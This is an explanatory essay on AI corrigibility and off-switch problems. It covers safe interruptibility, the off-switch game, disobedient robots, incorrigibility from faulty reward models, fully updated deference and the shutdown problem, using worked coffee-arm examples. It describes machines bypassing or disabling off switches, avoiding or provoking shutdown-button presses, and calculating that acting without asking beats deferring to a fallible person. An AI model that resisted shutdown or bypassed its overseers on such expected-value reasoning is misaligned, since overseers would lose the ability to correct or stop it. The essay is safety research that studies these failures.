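Suppose that outside, the warehouse robot can fetch a box (worth 1) or stand still (worth 0), and interruptions force it to stand still half the time. Ignoring the discount factor γ, Q-learning values the trip at 1 because it uses the value of the best next action, fetching, even when an interruption prevents it. Sarsa values the trip at 0.5, the average value of the actions the robot takes. Sorting inside is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot keeps going out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

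Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They fix Sarsa by having it calculate its target with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption. They leave open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy can be safely interruptible.

The proofs require the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if the button always works in a given situation. The button therefore has to fail sometimes, which is awkward because people may need it in an emergency. In one version, the chance that pressing it works is 1 − c ÷ √n, where n is the number of times the robot has been in that situation. With c at 1, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the robot less chance to explore.

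The method also discards the person's reason for stopping the robot. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already written the correct reward function, so the robot has nothing new to learn from a stop about what she wants. But if the coffee arm's reward function leaves out the laptop, the arm will move over the keyboard again even after its owner has stopped it there.

Such a learner also doesn't prepare for stops, so a robot arm that learns this way could be holding a full cup when someone switches it off. Orseau and Armstrong mention robots that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night, which ought to take precautions beforehand. They say this may need a completely different solution.

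### Treating a stop as evidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the person's reason for switching the robot off. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot tries to maximise the person's reward without knowing what it is. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off; or defer, by proposing the action and letting her decide whether to switch it off.

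Suppose the coffee arm is considering a route over the laptop. The route is worth +4 if the owner doesn't mind, which the arm thinks has a probability of 0.6, and −6 if she does. Then

act: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−6) = 0

switch off: 0

defer to an owner who never errs: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

Deferring is worth more because she stops the arm in exactly the cases where the route is bad. If she makes the wrong decision at a rate e, deferring is worth

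0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−6) × e = 2.4(1 − 2e)

That is 1.92 if she errs 10% of the time, and 0 if her decisions are no better than coin tosses.

The advantage of deferring depends on how the arm reads a stop. If the arm treated a stop as a random event, deferring would only average the results of acting and switching off, and an average can't be higher than the better of the two. But the arm doesn't have to assume that its owner is teaching. A literal reading is sufficient as long as she chooses what is better for her often enough.

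The arm's confidence matters as much as her reliability. With the same payoffs of +4 and −6, the values are:

| Arm's belief that the route is fine | Act | Defer, she never errs | Defer, she errs 10% of the time | Deferring is best if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 2.40 | 1.92 | 50% |
| 90% | 3.00 | 3.60 | 3.18 | 14% |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.56 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.60 | Never strictly best |

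A confident machine therefore has a reason to bypass anyone who makes occasional mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, arguing that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's worth follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

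gain from deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot)

Here s measures how much more willing she becomes to let the action proceed as its worth rises. The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain about that worth, and less when it has a strong opinion either way. A designer could make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend representing the real uncertainty as accurately as possible.

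### When obedience costs value

The same trade-off appears when a person gives a robot a series of orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that acts on the preferences it infers from all her orders so far. If she sometimes errs and the second robot has a correct model of her, the second robot does better on average, but only by disobeying some orders. As it learns her preferences, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. Milli and colleagues think a car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who turns on manual mode by accident.

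A robot with an incomplete list of features may disobey when it shouldn't. Suppose the coffee arm's owner stops it because the cup is too close to her body, and distance from her body isn't on its list. If no weighting of the listed features makes stopping the best choice, the arm won't obey even her first order. In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still did better than the blindly obedient one.

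Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. After each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action had it inferred her preferences from that order alone. If its list is complete, the actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the list is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders was enough to improve results. For now, they advise erring on the side of obedience.

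### A fault that uncertainty doesn't cover

The trial period can't catch every error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that mistakenly records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot seems to predict the person's choices perfectly, so it passes the trial, then performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to stop.

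In Carey's main example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, and scores the bad outcome as +54. This robot is still uncertain, but only between 2 and 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. Adding a stop instruction doesn't help if the robot weighs it like any other instruction, because stopping is worth 0 and the robot expects at least 2 from the risky action.

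With a faulty robot, the bad outcome occurs in 5% of cases, which lowers the average value by 2.5. Even if all the other cases were worth the maximum of 2, they would add only 1.9. The person therefore expects a loss from using the robot, no matter what orders she gives.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this robot, because the truth isn't among the possibilities the robot considers. Defenders of their approach can reply that designers should include more possibilities, as Milli and colleagues recommend. Carey objects that no machine can feasibly reason about every possible world and set of values, and that people need a stop button most when the designers have missed something.

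### When there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide. Suppose that by watching its owner for a week, the coffee arm could find out for certain whether she minds the route. Disabling the switch and watching would be worth 2.4, while deferring to her today would be worth 1.92 if she errs 10% of the time.

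*Fully updated deference*, an article on the forum LessWrong, turns this into a general objection. Once a machine has learned everything it can from people, it learns nothing new when they decide to stop it, so it gains nothing by deferring. A machine that foresees this may resist earlier, because it has to stay switched on to use what it will learn.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) accepts that if designers could specify a learning process that reliably arrived at people's true values, they could safely let the machine improve itself at any speed. The danger is a machine that has finished learning and is still wrong. The article imagines an AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Stopping the AI might change its estimate of the colour, but not its goal of making paperclips.

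*Fully updated deference* also considers keeping the machine permanently uncertain, but each way of doing so removes the reason to defer. If people's behaviour reveals nothing about their values, the machine has no reason to expect them to choose well. If their behaviour is reasonably good under every remaining possibility about what they value, the machine can probably find an option that is better under all of them. For example, if it can't tell whether people want paperclips or staples, it can fill half the universe with each.

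This objection and Carey's example concern the same weakness. Uncertainty makes a machine correctable only about questions it considers open.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

Even a machine with a correct model may do better by not asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete files. The person knows her operating system's version, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

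| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse when she has version 1.0 and agree when she has version 2.0. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1. If the assistant instead runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1.75. No plan has a higher average, so it is best for the assistant to sometimes act without asking, even though she never errs and both want the same result. Part of the benefit is that she can now infer from being asked that the assistant has version 2.0 code.

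Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to the human without loss if she knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. Partial improvements in her knowledge or in what it can tell her can make it defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks before running code when she knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, it runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

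Although she gets more in these examples when the assistant bypasses her, Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may not represent everything she cares about. A designer may then reasonably accept a lower score in return for more deference.

### Does a machine have to value learning?

The case for deferring relies on a theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the theorem covers only agents that maximise expected reward and are certain that they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic machine should allow that it may update wrongly. In some situations, such a machine does best to refuse free information.

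Mishearing a person can also make deferring worse than acting. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant decides whether to book a hotel for Alice, who will value it at somewhere between −10 and 90, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5, if the assistant always understands her answer. If it confuses yes and no with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, which is worse than booking without asking when e is above about 1.2%.

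Neth's arguments show that uncertainty about what people want isn't enough to guarantee that a machine will defer to them, though they don't show that any particular machine would resist being stopped.

### Accepting stops as a rule

In the off-switch game, the machine accepts a stop only if it calculates that accepting is the better choice. A designer can instead try to make the machine accept a stop regardless of what the stop reveals. Soares and colleagues set out conditions for this in 2015, when they introduced the term "corrigible". *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises the conditions: the machine should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the press, build the same property into any new agents it creates, and otherwise pursue its goal.

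Simply rewarding shutdown doesn't work, because a machine with a large enough reward for shutting down will try to get itself shut down. Utility indifference sets the reward for shutting down equal to what the machine expected from carrying on. If the coffee arm expects 2.4 from a delivery, it also gets 2.4 for stopping. But Carey shows that a simple version is fragile. The robot will accept a stop if it would lose slightly by avoiding the button, but even a slight gain, perhaps from reusing the button's parts, will make it avoid the button.

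A later version, causal indifference, gives the machine a reason to prepare for whichever instruction comes but no reason to influence which one it is. This is an improvement, but *Human Control* (2023) still concluded that nobody had found an algorithm that made machines accept corrective instructions across plausible toy examples. *The shutdown problem* (2024) gives part of the reason, using three theorems to argue that an agent which meets a few harmless-looking conditions will often interfere with its shutdown button. It may keep people from pressing the button or get them to press it, and it will do so even at some expense to its other goals.

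Some newer proposals change how the machine compares outcomes. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes work by Nayebi that uses a lexicographic ordering, in which the machine compares options on the most important criterion first and uses the next one only to break ties. If accepting stops comes first, no coffee delivery can outweigh it, however valuable. A fine of 5 for blocking a stop fails once the delivery is worth more than 5. Nayebi proves that the framework meets criteria for corrigibility without any uncertainty about preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation*, which also does not rely on uncertainty, converts an existing goal into one that accepts updates, but it needs an extension to cover new agents.

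The conditions are also open to dispute. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes them depend on the circumstances and drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, since a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe might rightly encourage people to stop it. A coffee arm that detects its grip slipping, for example, should be allowed to ask its owner to stop it.

A machine that follows a rule of this kind can still learn. The arm can stop at once, whatever it calculates, and afterwards treat the stop as evidence when it plans tomorrow's route. Carey proposes giving the job of stopping to a small module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the program is faulty. The machine must also have no incentive to remove or damage the module.

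How a machine reads a stop still affects what it does before anyone tries to stop it. A robot arm that treats stops as penalties could obey every stop and still learn to pass over the laptop when its owner looks away. A rule that only requires the machine to obey stops would allow this, so the rule also has to cover ways of preventing them.
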